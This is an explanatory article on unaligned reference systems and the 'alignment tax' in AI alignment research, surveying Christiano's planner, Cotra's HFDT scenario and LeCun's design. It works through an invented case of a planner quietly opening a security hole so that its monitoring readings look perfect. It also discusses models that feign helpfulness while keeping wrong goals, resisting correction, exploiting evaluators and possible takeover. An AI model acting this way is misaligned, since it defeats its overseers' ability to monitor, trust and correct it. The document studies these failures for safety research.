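# Unaligned reference systems in alignment research and the capability cost of safety

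## What is an unaligned reference system, and why compare safe designs with one?

An unaligned reference system is a specific AI design, possibly a dangerous one, whose performance researchers try to match with safer designs. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. Paul Christiano described the practice in March 2018 under the name "unaligned benchmark". He keeps one particular algorithm in mind, asks how it could cause trouble, and then looks for a safer variant that performs nearly as well. He makes the comparison because the further safe designs fall short of the original, the stronger the competitive pressure on everyone to give up on aligned AI and accept the risk.

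In 2018, Christiano examined a planning algorithm that searches for sequences of actions whose predicted results humans would rate highly. He had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and gone to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. He was working at the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021).

Comparing a safe design with an unaligned rival shows how much the safe design sacrifices. Christiano has pointed out that anyone who wants to avoid building an unsafe AI can build a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much they give up by doing so. He also describes a more realistic case, in which an AI proposes an unusual design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument that no physicist can follow. Its overseers can approve the design and see what happens, or they can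 forbid whatever they do not understand. Forbidding it permanently rules out a large range of things the AI could have done, which a competitor with no such rule could still do.

In machine learning, "benchmark" more commonly means a set of scored tasks, such as a collection of programming problems. "Test suite" is a clearer name for that. Researchers can run the same test suite on a safe design and on its reference system. If a system with a safety measure scores 80 percent on the programming problems, a developer still needs the same system's score without the measure to know how much the measure reduces performance. When the reference system exists only on paper, researchers have to compare the designs by argument instead.

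### Alignment, rewards and training

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, since it was trying to do what the operator wanted. An unaligned system can therefore outperform an aligned one, so it makes sense to ask how much performance is lost by making a system aligned.

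He also concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise. Nobody has settled what it means for an AI system to have a motive, and he thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motives with the objective its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people make maximizing it the aim of their lives. A reference system is only *possibly* unaligned because its designers cannot infer its motives from its training objective.

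In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define the problem by behavior instead. They ask how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. By that definition, the assistant who comes home with apples arguably fails. Experiments tend to rely on something closer to this definition because behavior is much easier to observe than motive.

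The DeepMind agenda also defines the standard terms for systems that act. At each step, an agent takes an action, such as a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. Its *policy* is the rule that turns everything it has done and observed so far into probabilities for its next action. A *reward function* gives the agent a number at every step, and *reinforcement learning* is training that adjusts the policy to make those numbers large. In one common version, the agent maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

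Atari games come with a score that can serve as the reward, but for a task like running a business, the goal exists only in the intentions of the person who wants it done. Leike and colleagues therefore propose learning the reward function. A user gives feedback on what the agent does, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the predictions. Reinforcement learning then rewards any behavior the learned function scores highly, including behavior that scores well for the wrong reasons. For example, an agent might exploit a bug in its simulated environment or cheat when nobody is supervising it.

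Most developers of large language models train them in two stages. In *pretraining*, a large neural network learns to predict enormous quantities of text. In *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training steers the network toward the behavior the developer wants, often by reinforcement learning with a reward function that another model has learned from human judgments. Because much of the safety training happens during fine-tuning, a developer can get a model to compare with the finished one by keeping a copy from before fine-tuning or by repeating fine-tuning without the safety part.

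### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano asks that a method of alignment be secure, competitive and scalable.

A secure method works even in the least convenient world, where nature behaves like an adversary. Watching a system perform well for a while does not establish this, so the researcher needs an argument. Christiano hopes for systems that never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. He does not expect good output on every input. He defends the strict standard partly as a form of self-discipline, because researchers facing an uncertain future can easily conclude that a method will probably be fine, and having to show why it works makes that mistake harder to make.

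A competitive alignment method yields systems about as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means. It does not require much more data or computation, or forbid developers from using particular techniques. Christiano would count a method as a success if the extra resources it required grew more slowly than the total, so that the share going to alignment shrank toward zero as systems became more powerful. A method that took 10 percent of resources at every scale would not meet this standard. If the extra resources grew as the square root of the total, a project with 100 units would use 10 of them for alignment, or 10 percent, and a project with 10,000 units would use 100, or 1 percent.

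Christiano's main reason for this requirement is that a developer can't use an uncompetitive method unless others do too. If controlling an AI system makes it less efficient, the developers who accept the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems, and careful developers will lose ground to them. Regulation could hold everyone to the same standard, but he calls domestic enforcement already a huge headache and thinks the international problem is worse, since a country that handicapped its own AI industry would risk being overtaken by a less prudent one. He does expect society to sacrifice some efficiency for reliable alignment, but argues that coordination gets harder as the sacrifice grows. This argument depends on a prediction about how companies and governments behave under pressure, and a researcher could doubt that prediction and still accept the rest of the method.

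Another reason to aim for competitiveness, however people behave, is that it is fairly easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive but very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive one will fall behind. If a method forbids some technique, its designers know they have given something up, but not how important that technique will be in ten years.

Leike and colleagues adopted nearly the same requirement in the same year and called it "economical". They said that training aligned agents should have no drawbacks in cost or performance compared with other ways of training agents, so that nobody has an incentive to create unaligned ones. They were less strict than Christiano about security, and wanted a minimal viable product and enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

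A scalable method works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Christiano thinks requiring scalability probably rules out any method with a hand-written reward function, because a reward that only approximates what people want is likely to fail once the agent becomes sophisticated enough. A method that does not scale also needs continual new alignment research to keep up with advancing capabilities, and that expense can make it uncompetitive.

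The reference system turns these requirements into a task that a researcher can start on. In an online discussion of the requirements, Christiano said he was looking for a general recipe that would take the intermediate products of an AI research program (its hardware, type of model, and optimization algorithms) and use them to produce a benign AI that can compete with whatever the program would otherwise have built. He expected such recipes to exist for some programs and not for others. He thought a proof of failure would also be useful, because showing that a program is dangerous could convince people to treat it with care.

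A commenter objected that having a recipe for each of two research programs does not guarantee a recipe for a system that combines them, so one would eventually have to treat the whole world as a single research program. Christiano agreed that some combinations would bring new problems. He planned to handle one technique, then another, then the two together, choosing the order by guessing what developers will deploy. The objection does limit what a single comparison can establish, because even if a safe design matches one reference system, a stronger unaligned design may still exist.

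### The alignment tax

Researchers call the cost of choosing the safe design the *alignment tax*, or sometimes the safety tax. LessWrong, a discussion forum, defines it as the extra cost to developers of making sure a system is aligned instead of building an unaligned one. The cost can be money, developer time, computation or lost performance.

The idea predates the term "unaligned reference system." *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a page posted on the website Arbital on 22 February 2017, compares two projects racing to build an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with broad rather than specialized abilities. Both have the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project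 will need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. It would therefore take at least three years if the reckless project takes two, and at least eight if the reckless project takes six.

He argued mostly from other kinds of engineering. The Arbital page cites NASA, which has written almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and surgeons, who take longer to operate on people than they would on large plants that they were free to kill a tenth of the time. It also lists specific sources of delay in an AI project, such as extra modules for monitoring, human approval of major decisions, and a ban on renting outside computers that the project cannot trust. These comparisons make some delay very believable, but the 50 percent figure is a judgment that isn't based on measurements of an AI project. In the dialogue *Security Mindset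 and the Logistic Success Curve*, which the online essay *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* quotes, one character calls the same estimate a very optimistic lower bound.

Yudkowsky's page does not use the word "tax". The earliest quotation in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from a talk Christiano gave in San Francisco in 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. He credited the idea to Yudkowsky but described a somewhat different quantity. Yudkowsky had counted time, whereas Christiano spoke of a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent or intelligent. He described the tax as the cost he incurs if he insists on alignment.

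That October, Christiano posted the talk's overview diagram in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). It divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with the effects of AI. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented that the diagram applies the tax only to alignment. This distinction affects which expenses count toward the tax. Making a system's abilities more reliable also costs money, but developers of an unaligned system would often want the same work done.

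The talk offered two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to persuade individual developers to accept it or, according to the EA Forum's summary, to help groups coordinate so that they all accept it together. Shah included part of AI policy in this approach. His example was the debate over whether to publish GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, which had allowed researchers to develop ways of detecting machine-written text.

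The other way is to reduce the tax. Researchers can advance algorithms that are already easy to align, so that these develop ahead of the rest, or they can make the algorithms developers use anyway easier to align. Work with a reference system mainly does the second. It starts from a possibly unaligned algorithm and seeks an aligned version with a tax low enough that developers would choose it. Reducing the tax also makes it easier to persuade developers to accept it.

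LessWrong describes two extreme cases. With "No Tax", aligning a system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning the system loses all of its performance, so a developer must either deploy an unaligned system or go without any benefit from AI. According to the glossary, the truth probably lies somewhere between. A tax can in principle also be negative, when a safety measure improves performance. *Safety without alignment*, a 2023 paper by Kornai and colleagues quoted in Wiktionary, claims such a "safety dividend" for its own proposal.

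### On paper and in experiments

Researchers make the comparison in theory or by experiment. In the theoretical form, which Christiano described in 2018, the reference system is a design that nobody needs to build. Researchers reason about how it would behave with very powerful networks, and then about whether some change would remove the danger with little loss of capability. In the experimental form, the reference system is a real model without the safety measure under study, called the *unaligned counterpart*. Researchers run it and the safer model on the same test suite.

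Experimental use followed soon after the talk, and Wiktionary quotes two examples. Askell and colleagues reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes". Ouyang and colleagues wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that they wanted to avoid a tax because it gives people a reason to use models that are unaligned but more capable. This reasoning applies Christiano's argument from competition to models that already existed.

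A theoretical argument can cover systems far stronger than any that exist, but its conclusion is only as reliable as its assumptions about how those systems would behave. An experiment produces numbers, but only for current models and the safety measure tested. That measure may have little to do with alignment in Christiano's sense, since a model can learn to refuse dangerous requests without trying any harder to do what its user wants. Theory and experiment can also lead to different conclusions about the same method. Fine-tuning a model on human ratings might work without lowering its scores on any test suite available today, yet still fail in a theoretical analysis if the ratings stop tracking what people want once the model can do things that the raters do not understand.

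## Which system should researchers choose as the reference?

Both the theoretical and the experimental comparison depend on which unaligned system researchers pick. A good reference system is specified well enough to reason about, capable enough to matter, and unsafe for reasons researchers can explain clearly. It is also a system developers would probably build if nobody solved alignment. These criteria follow from the comparison's purpose, which is to find out what a developer gives up by choosing a safe design.

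Researchers need a reference system described in enough detail that they can change one part and ask how much capability would be lost. "A superintelligent AI" is too vague, because it doesn't specify what data the system learned from, where its reward comes from or how it picks an action. The description can still leave out details that don't affect the argument. Christiano skipped many details of his 2018 planner, and gave a method for training one of its parts that he said was not a good one, because his argument didn't depend on these choices.

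The reference also has to be something people would build, because Christiano's argument from competition applies only to systems that would compete with the safe design. If researchers compare a safe design with a machine that no company could afford, they may reject a good design because it performs worse than that machine.

Capability matters because weak systems are easy to match. A safe chess program might play as well as an unsafe one, but a developer would learn very little from that about how much capability a system that runs a company would lose by being made safe. Researchers disagree about how much capability to demand. According to the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, is more willing than Christiano to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. If researchers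 took an equally narrow AI as their reference, settling for such an AI would appear to sacrifice no capability.

Without a clear account of the danger, a researcher can't tell whether modifying the system has removed the danger or only hidden it. The system might already be safe, in which case developers can build it as it is and there is no alignment tax to measure.

It is hard to meet all of these criteria at once. Researchers can describe existing systems precisely, and developers have been willing to build them, but most of these systems are too weak to show the failures that worry alignment researchers. A much more powerful system would show those failures, but its details are guesswork. Researchers usually compromise by taking an existing training method and supposing that it keeps working at a much larger scale.

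### Christiano's case for known methods

In November 2016, Christiano argued that this compromise should be the largest focus of alignment research. He used the term *prosaic AGI* for an AI that can replicate human behavior but that developers build without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. They would use roughly the learning methods they already have, with far more computation. He thought they would most likely use reinforcement learning to push such a system past human ability.

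Christiano's example is an organization that a reinforcement learning system runs to maximize profit. It could make and sell cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it could also influence government policy or extort people. Its shareholders might capture the profits while they control its hardware and reward signal, and existing laws might restrain it while it is weak. Christiano saw no ready way to make it represent the shareholders' interests once it became much more powerful than they were.

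Researchers could reason about such a system in 2016 because they could already write code that might produce it, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment. But they had no idea how to write code for the leading alignment proposals, which were research projects with unpredictable timetables. Christiano concluded that having the powerful AI in front of them might make researchers several times more efficient, but would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution.

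He put the chance that powerful AI would be prosaic above 10 percent and thought that was enough to justify the work, especially because the chance was higher if powerful AI came soon. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by starting before they know the details of the future system. Suppose an unknown detail has several possible answers, the most likely of which has probability *p*, and work aimed at one answer is useless if another is correct. If an hour of work aimed at the correct answer is worth *V*, an hour aimed at the most likely answer has an expected worth of *pV*. Knowing the correct answer in advance would raise that to *V*, so waiting for it makes each hour at most 1/*p* times as valuable. If *p* is 25 percent, each hour becomes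 at most four times as valuable.

A commenter objected that the limit should depend on the *least* likely value, because a field that divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities gains the most from learning the correct value when that value was thought unlikely. Christiano answered that he was considering the first unit of effort, which a researcher would spend on the most likely value. He agreed that an unlucky researcher might accomplish far less than one who had known what to work on.

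One objection to this is that someone may discover a way of building AI that works on different principles, which would make work on the old one worthless. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes this objection and points to humans, whose ability to plot and deceive grows quickly with their intelligence. Christiano replies that whatever people build will probably use many of the same techniques as prosaic AGI, so researchers will have to deal with the problems those techniques cause anyway. He also thought that working with a concrete model was one of the best ways to make progress, even for researchers who were sure that at least one big conceptual change was coming.

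This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't justify the comparison. Researchers who learn why reinforcement learning goes wrong may be able to use that knowledge in a new paradigm. But if they find that their safe design performs 5 percent worse than a prosaic reference, they can't infer how it would perform against a system from the new paradigm.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, objected for a different reason. They believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that people would first have to understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that claims of impossibility are very hard to get right, because they have to cover every solution anyone could think of. If strong evidence of impossibility did appear, developers could not plan to catch up on alignment after building the AI and would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

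### Four choices

Christiano's 2018 planner is the most precisely specified of the references researchers have proposed. Its search uses roughly the algorithm behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games such as chess and Go. Christiano thought that with very powerful networks the planner could plausibly outcompete humans decisively, and he explained in detail why it would be unsafe. Its weakness as a reference is that developers might never build it. DeepMind's success with games made it reasonable in 2018 to guess that they would build a general planner of this kind, but a guess about one algorithm can easily be wrong.

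In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra chose a training strategy she called "human feedback on diverse tasks", or HFDT. An imaginary company, Magma, uses it to train one large network, Alex, to do any research job that a human scientist could do remotely at a computer. Alex sees an image of the screen and outputs keystrokes. It first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and finally trains by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics puzzles, games, programming and business advice. Human evaluators decide its reward, sometimes deferring to an automatic measure such as the score in a game.

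Cotra called this the "baseline" version because it only combines techniques that developers had already used to train leading models. A team with the right network, enough computation and money for human labor could have started on it right away. She left out methods that had not yet produced a leading model, such as feedback on a network's internal computation and advanced forms of amplification, in which humans use many copies of a model to help supervise it. A researcher who proposes one of those methods as a safe design can therefore compare it with HFDT to find its added cost.

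She made three assumptions about the training and the company:

- Magma races forward, training the most powerful model it can without stopping before the point where its models could defeat humanity.
- HFDT scales far enough to produce models that can advance science on their own.
- Magma makes only a "naive safety effort", which means that it works hard on everyday misbehavior but takes only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

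Under these assumptions, Cotra thinks a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not, mainly because human evaluators make mistakes and Alex would earn more reward by exploiting those mistakes than by being honest. She says she made the assumptions about racing and safety effort to see what would happen without special precautions, not because she believes them. She finds the assumption about scaling plausible but does not defend it. One critic objected that automated science requires abilities that HFDT, as she describes it, could not teach. If so, the system fails the capability criterion, and the danger she describes does not arise.

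The naive safety effort also determines which costs count toward the tax. Magma already trains Alex not to lie, break the law or promote extremism, because a model that did these things would not be commercially viable. A researcher who uses Alex as the reference therefore counts only the cost of further protection against takeover, not the cost of ordinary product safety. Both costs would count if the reference were an untrained or purely helpful model. Either reference is acceptable, but the two taxes are not comparable because they include different costs.

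Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky proposed a practice called *nearcasting*, which can produce a new reference whenever methods change. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes it as answering strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen very soon or in a world otherwise much like today's. He took the idea from election forecasters who estimate who would win if the vote were held today, which is easier than predicting the real result. His own nearcast borrows Magma and HFDT from Cotra and supposes that Magma could develop transformative AI (AI that greatly speeds up science and technology) within about a year.

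Karnofsky changes one of Cotra's assumptions by assuming that Magma can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without worrying that a competitor will deploy a similar but less safe system first. This affects the comparison because Magma could then use a safety method that takes an extra year, which a company racing to deploy as fast as possible could not.

Karnofsky admits that any nearcast will probably look silly in some respects later, and that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He thinks nearcasters need to judge which details are too specific to predict. For example, we can reasonably predict that the world will get warmer over several decades, but not whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks from now. Similarly, a nearcaster can predict that developers will keep using trial and error to train large networks without predicting which type of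 network they will use. *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* used nearcasting to judge how promising different directions in alignment research were.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a system that works quite differently. His slides from April 2022 divide it into modules (LeCun, 2022). A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and a cost module computes the system's "discomfort". An actor then looks for the best sequence of actions, while a short-term memory stores states and their costs and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the task. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argued that someone might build this system, because LeCun had been ahead of mainstream research before and was running Meta's AI laboratory, which had enormous resources.

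LeCun also claimed that the design would lead to controllable and even kind AI. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that it could do so only if somebody solved a hard technical problem (*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2023). Part of the cost module, the "intrinsic cost", plays a role loosely like innate human drives such as pain, and designers do not know how to write one that produces the motives they want. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate future costs. Once the AI can invent new technology, it can consider situations unlike any in history. If the critic wrongly gives some bizarre situation a low cost, a search for low-cost plans will tend to find it.

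*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply that calls LeCun's design H-JEPA, quotes this argument and adds that people rushing to build powerful AI are already doing the same thing, so the problem is unsolved even in humans. The reply also suggests changes to the design and argues that LeCun's proposal is worth studying even if nobody builds it, because finding its problems would train researchers to check alignment proposals written by AI. This is a sensible reason to study the design, but it would not make the design a good measure of what a safe system has to compete with.

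Byrnes found the modular design easier to reason about than a single large network. Even if researchers can't interpret the numbers inside each module, they know which module predicts the world and which judges plans, so they can consider changing one directly. A commenter warned that the modules' labels could be misleading, since planning and values might end up in the world model during training.

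Byrnes's experience also counts against Christiano's hope that lessons will carry over between paradigms. He said he mostly did not find research on aligning language models relevant to his own work, and that one of his recent posts would be utterly useless to people who work on those models. He also pointed out that a brain-like AI might evaluate its own thoughts internally, as a person does with perhaps a billion ideas over a lifetime. Humans could not label all those thoughts as good or bad, so a safety method that relies on human ratings might have no equivalent in such a system.

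### Resemblance to the systems of 2026

The frontier systems of 2026 are language models that developers train with large-scale reinforcement learning to act through tools, such as web browsers and programs that run code. The table compares them with the three designs. Nearcasting has no row because it takes its design from whatever developers are using at the time.

| System | How it learns about the world | Where its reward or cost comes from | How it chooses actions |
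|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's planner (2018) | Predicts its own future actions and observations | A model of human scores | Networks guide a search over sequences of actions |
| HFDT (2022) | Predicts text and video, then imitates people | Human judgments and automatic scores | The network outputs each action |
| LeCun's design (2022) | A world model predicts future states | A built-in cost and a learned critic | An actor searches for a low-cost sequence |
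| Frontier models (2026) | Mostly predict text, with images and other data | Human judgments, other models and automatic checks | The network writes out reasoning and calls to tools |

HFDT is clearly the closest. Cotra was right about the order of training, the mixture of human and automatic rewards, and an AI that works through a computer. Her simplifying assumptions fit less well, because she imagined one giant training run followed by a clear separation between the laboratory and the outside world. She said at the time that she actually expected developers to train models continuously over many years, with most later training coming from experience in use.

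Systems trained by similar methods may not be equally dangerous. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that humans could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned and that developers had done relatively little reinforcement learning on tasks with long-term goals in the real world. At the start of 2024, he had given such training a 20 to 25 percent chance of causing catastrophic misalignment, compared with 5 to 10 percent for large-scale training to predict text. By late 2025, he had lowered his estimate for text prediction to 1 to 5 percent, but he still considered long-term reinforcement learning the most worrying possibility.

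Hubinger also said that developers were clearly moving toward such training. He pointed to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model must run a business profitably over a long period. Training models on tasks like that would reward them for acquiring resources and influence, and each step in that direction would bring real systems closer to Alex. There is already some evidence of agents exploiting the way people score them. Ajeya Cotra reported on LessWrong that METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group, investigated the agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident and found that the agents had developed a method of cheating.

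LeCun's design could still become the better choice. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* restates Byrnes's view that progress in language models has not solved the alignment problem for brain-like systems, whose explicit reward functions would need careful design. In a 2025 discussion of his views, one commenter estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000, and might cost $30,000 five years later. At that price, many more groups could experiment with alternatives. The commenter did not think that such considerations, without help from language models, justified more than about a 25 percent chance of human-level AI within ten years.

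### How a reference goes out of date

A reference system can be an excellent choice and still become useless within a few years, because developers of unaligned AI keep improving their methods. Suppose that a safe design completes 70 percent of the tasks in a test suite and that a reference from 2022 completes 72 percent. The safe design looks competitive. If a new unaligned system completes 90 percent, the real gap is 20 percentage points, and a researcher who keeps using the old reference will still report a gap of 2. (These numbers are invented.)

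A safety measure can also hold AI systems back more when they start doing a different kind of work. If a person must approve everything an AI does, and each approval takes 30 seconds, a model that answers one question at a time is delayed by half a minute per question, which many users would tolerate. An agent that makes 600 tool calls to finish one project would need five hours of approvals. A researcher who used the question-answering model as the reference would badly underestimate how much the same rule slows the agent.

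An old reference can also make safety seem to sacrifice more capability than it does. Christiano imagined his planner using networks much more powerful than any that existed. Researchers who insisted on matching it might reject a safe design that could easily keep up with the systems people are building. The planner would still be useful for studying what goes wrong when a search optimizes human approval, but it would be a poor standard for judging whether a design is competitive.

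Karnofsky's practice deals with part of this problem, because he intends people to repeat it. He hopes they will learn from seeing how their conclusions change as the world changes, though he doubts this would be very good feedback. Researchers can also describe a safety method as a set of changes to a training procedure and apply those changes to the next procedure, as Christiano wanted to do with his general recipes. They still have to check that the changes work and measure again how much they reduce capability.

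Replacing the reference every year makes results harder to compare over time. If the gap between the safe system and the reference rises from 5 points to 15, the safety method may have begun to reduce capability more, or the unaligned system may have gained an ability that the safe design can't use. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing the new safe design with both the old and new references on the same test suite.

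## How does a reference system show where a design fails?

With a detailed reference system, researchers can assume that every part works extremely well and figure out what the parts would do together. If the result is dangerous, they can identify which part caused it and try to replace only that part. Christiano did this with his planner in 2018.

### The parts of the planner

The planner has three learned parts, which all train at the same time.

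The *generative model* predicts what the system will observe if it takes certain actions. It trains on the record of what the planner has done and seen. Its score for each step is log p(aₜ | past) + log p(oₜ | past, aₜ), where aₜ is the action and oₜ is the observation that followed. Training raises the total over all steps, so the model learns to give a high probability to what happened next. Christiano admitted that this training method was not a good one.

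The *reward model* learns to predict human scores. People look at a sequence of actions, together with the observations that the generative model predicts, and score how good it looks. Christiano has them score the sequences that the system rates most promising, so they spend their time on plans that the planner might carry out.

The last part is a pair of functions, a *policy* that suggests the next action and a *value function* that estimates how much reward will follow. Both improve through tree search, roughly as in AlphaZero. The search starts from the present situation and explores a branching set of possible futures. The policy suggests which actions to explore, the generative model predicts the observations after each one, and the reward model scores them. The value function estimates the reward beyond the point where the search stops.

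Because the search examines many futures, it usually finds a better action than the policy alone would have picked. Training then adjusts the policy to suggest that action immediately and the value function to predict the search's estimate. The next search therefore starts with better suggestions and can look further ahead. Christiano discounts later rewards only a little, so the planner benefits from preparing for distant rewards.

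AlphaZero works this way in chess, but the rules of chess specify exactly what each move does and who has won. The planner has to learn both, and it learns what counts as winning from people's judgments of predictions shown on a screen.

### A plan that corrupts the readings

Suppose a company uses the planner to design and run a new computing cluster. People judge each plan by looking at the predicted performance readings. (Christiano suggested a cluster as one way to fill in the details of his argument. The scores below are invented.)

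During its search, the planner considers an honest design. The generative model predicts good readings with an occasional fault, and the reward model gives the design 8 out of 10. The planner also considers a plan that changes a few lines in a settings file and sends a routine-looking email to someone outside the company. The generative model predicts that the new settings will open a security hole, that the outsider will use it to alter the monitoring software, and that the readings will be perfect from then on. The evaluators would give this plan 10 because they see only the settings, the email and the perfect readings, and the reward model correctly predicts that score.

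The search chooses the plan that scores 10. This result then trains the policy to suggest similar changes earlier next time, and trains the value function to rate situations with a hole in the monitoring software as promising. Each part worked correctly. The generative model made an accurate prediction, the reward model accurately predicted what people would say, and the search found the highest available score.

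### What goes wrong in each part

The cluster plan shows a failure of the objective. The planner searches for sequences that look good to humans, and Christiano argues that pursuing this goal faithfully leads to bad outcomes. As the system improves, people can no longer follow the reasons for its individual actions and have to judge plans by their visible consequences. Because what a camera shows is far less constrained than what the world is like, it is usually easier to get an excellent picture by controlling the camera than by improving the world.

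People could try to catch such plans by inspecting the actions. Christiano expects this to work while plans are simple, but thinks it would already be hard to detect every covert plan by an AI as clever as a person. The search makes this worse because it ranks plans by human approval, so an attack that evaluators miss can rank highest.

Christiano also considered two ways to give better scores. Evaluators could favor futures in which people stay in control, with accurate information and the power to correct mistakes, or they could judge whether the future is good. The first approach fails because evaluators can check only whether people *appear* to be in control. If appearance and reality differ at all, the planner does better by taking real control and leaving people with the appearance, since real control lets it produce appealing observations for longer. Evaluators could look further ahead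 and check whether people get what they want when they try to use their control, but then they would have to judge whether the future is good, which is the second approach. Christiano thinks that is also unworkable, because it means judging the whole world in the distant future, after people have made many decisions about what kind of world they want.

The policy and value function can fail in a different way even if the reward is perfect. Many networks would perform well on the training data while pursuing the wrong goals. Christiano expects training to begin by producing a messy collection of rules of thumb, such as "administrator access is useful". A more capable policy can treat these rules as goals and reason backward from them, for example to find ways to get administrator access.

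More training will reward the policy for understanding what people want, but the policy can use this understanding in two ways. Its goals may move closer to being helpful, or it may keep its old goals and learn that it needs human approval to achieve them. Both policies would behave well in training, so we could not tell them apart by their scores. Christiano expected some of each, which would leave a model with somewhat wrong goals and a practical reason to seem helpful. An unusual situation, or an attacker who creates one, could then make it pursue those goals openly. If many copies of the model are in use, they could all fail at once.

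The reward model can also make its own mistakes. In the cluster example, it correctly predicted that people would approve. But it could give a very high score to some strange reading that any person would call terrible, because nothing like it appeared in training. Christiano pointed to adversarial examples, which are inputs that researchers construct to make a network give absurd answers. A weak agent will rarely come across such a case. A powerful agent has more influence over its surroundings, and therefore over what it observes. The strange cases it can reach will tend to be those in which it has gained that influence.

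People might be able to fix this failure by correctly labeling each case where the reward model gives a foolish score and adding it to the training data. Christiano worried that if these corrections never quite worked, developers might instead make it harder and harder for the system to alter its own observations, until its only remaining way to do so was to overpower the people in charge.

### What Christiano wanted to replace

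He proposed a different remedy for each failure. To fix the objective, he would replace unaided human scores with scores from amplification. A person judging the cluster plan could ask one copy of the model what the new settings do, ask another who will receive the email, and ask a third whether the settings and the email together could affect the monitoring software. The person would then use their answers to score the plan.

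For the policy and value function, he proposed combining adversarial training, verification and transparency. Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make the model behave badly and training it on them. Verification tries to establish that a network behaves acceptably across a range of inputs, including those nobody has tested. Transparency research tries to find out what a network is computing, so that people can notice a wrong goal before it affects behavior. He would use these methods together with amplification to make the reward model reliable.

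This leaves the search and the generative model in place, and they supply most of the planner's power. The modified system would be competitive if it met three conditions:

- The finished AI is only slightly larger or slower than the reference.
- It performs roughly as well as the reference.
- Training it takes only slightly more resources, and does not require too much human data.

Amplification makes these conditions hard to meet, since one judgment may require many copies of the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that judging a plan takes 1,000 runs of the model while proposing one takes a single run. Judging every plan would multiply the computation by about 1,000. If the system judges one plan in 10,000 and a reward model learns to predict the other scores, the extra computation is about 10 percent. This saving depends on the reward model predicting accurately for plans that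 were never judged, which is where it might fail.

Christiano stated the conditions for safety in terms of "bad" behavior, which he had not yet defined. His leading candidate was incorrigible behavior, such as resisting people's attempts to correct the AI. He needed three things to be true:

- Given enough time, the humans would not decide to do anything bad.
- If none of the AI agents does anything bad, a human using many of them through amplification does nothing bad either.
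- If the amplified system does nothing bad, the agent that learns from it does nothing bad on any input.

Together these form an argument by induction. People who behave acceptably get assistants, a new agent is trained on the result, and the process repeats with that agent as the assistant. If every step preserves good behavior, the last and most powerful agent will also behave well, but the argument fails if even one step doesn't. A definition of "bad" also has to be strict enough to rule out catastrophes and loose enough that avoiding bad behavior doesn't reduce performance much. Christiano claimed only that this research had a chance of working.

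### Propose an algorithm, then try to refute it

In 2021, Christiano described a general procedure that starts with an unaligned reference system. A researcher proposes an algorithm that might match the system safely, then looks for a plausible story in which the algorithm either falls short of the reference or produces an egregiously misaligned AI, one that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If the researcher finds even one such story, they reject the algorithm and propose another.

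Christiano illustrated the procedure with proposals he had worked on. He rejected the planner, which relied on human scores, because of stories like the one about corrupted readings. Amplification gives the evaluators assistants who can point out consequences they missed. To refute it, he imagined an AI that learns a model of physics by watching an enormous amount of video. The model predicts what cameras will show and what happens off screen, such as which code a computer is running. The assistants can't find this model by dividing up the work, because the search that produced it was far larger than anything they can do when answering a question.

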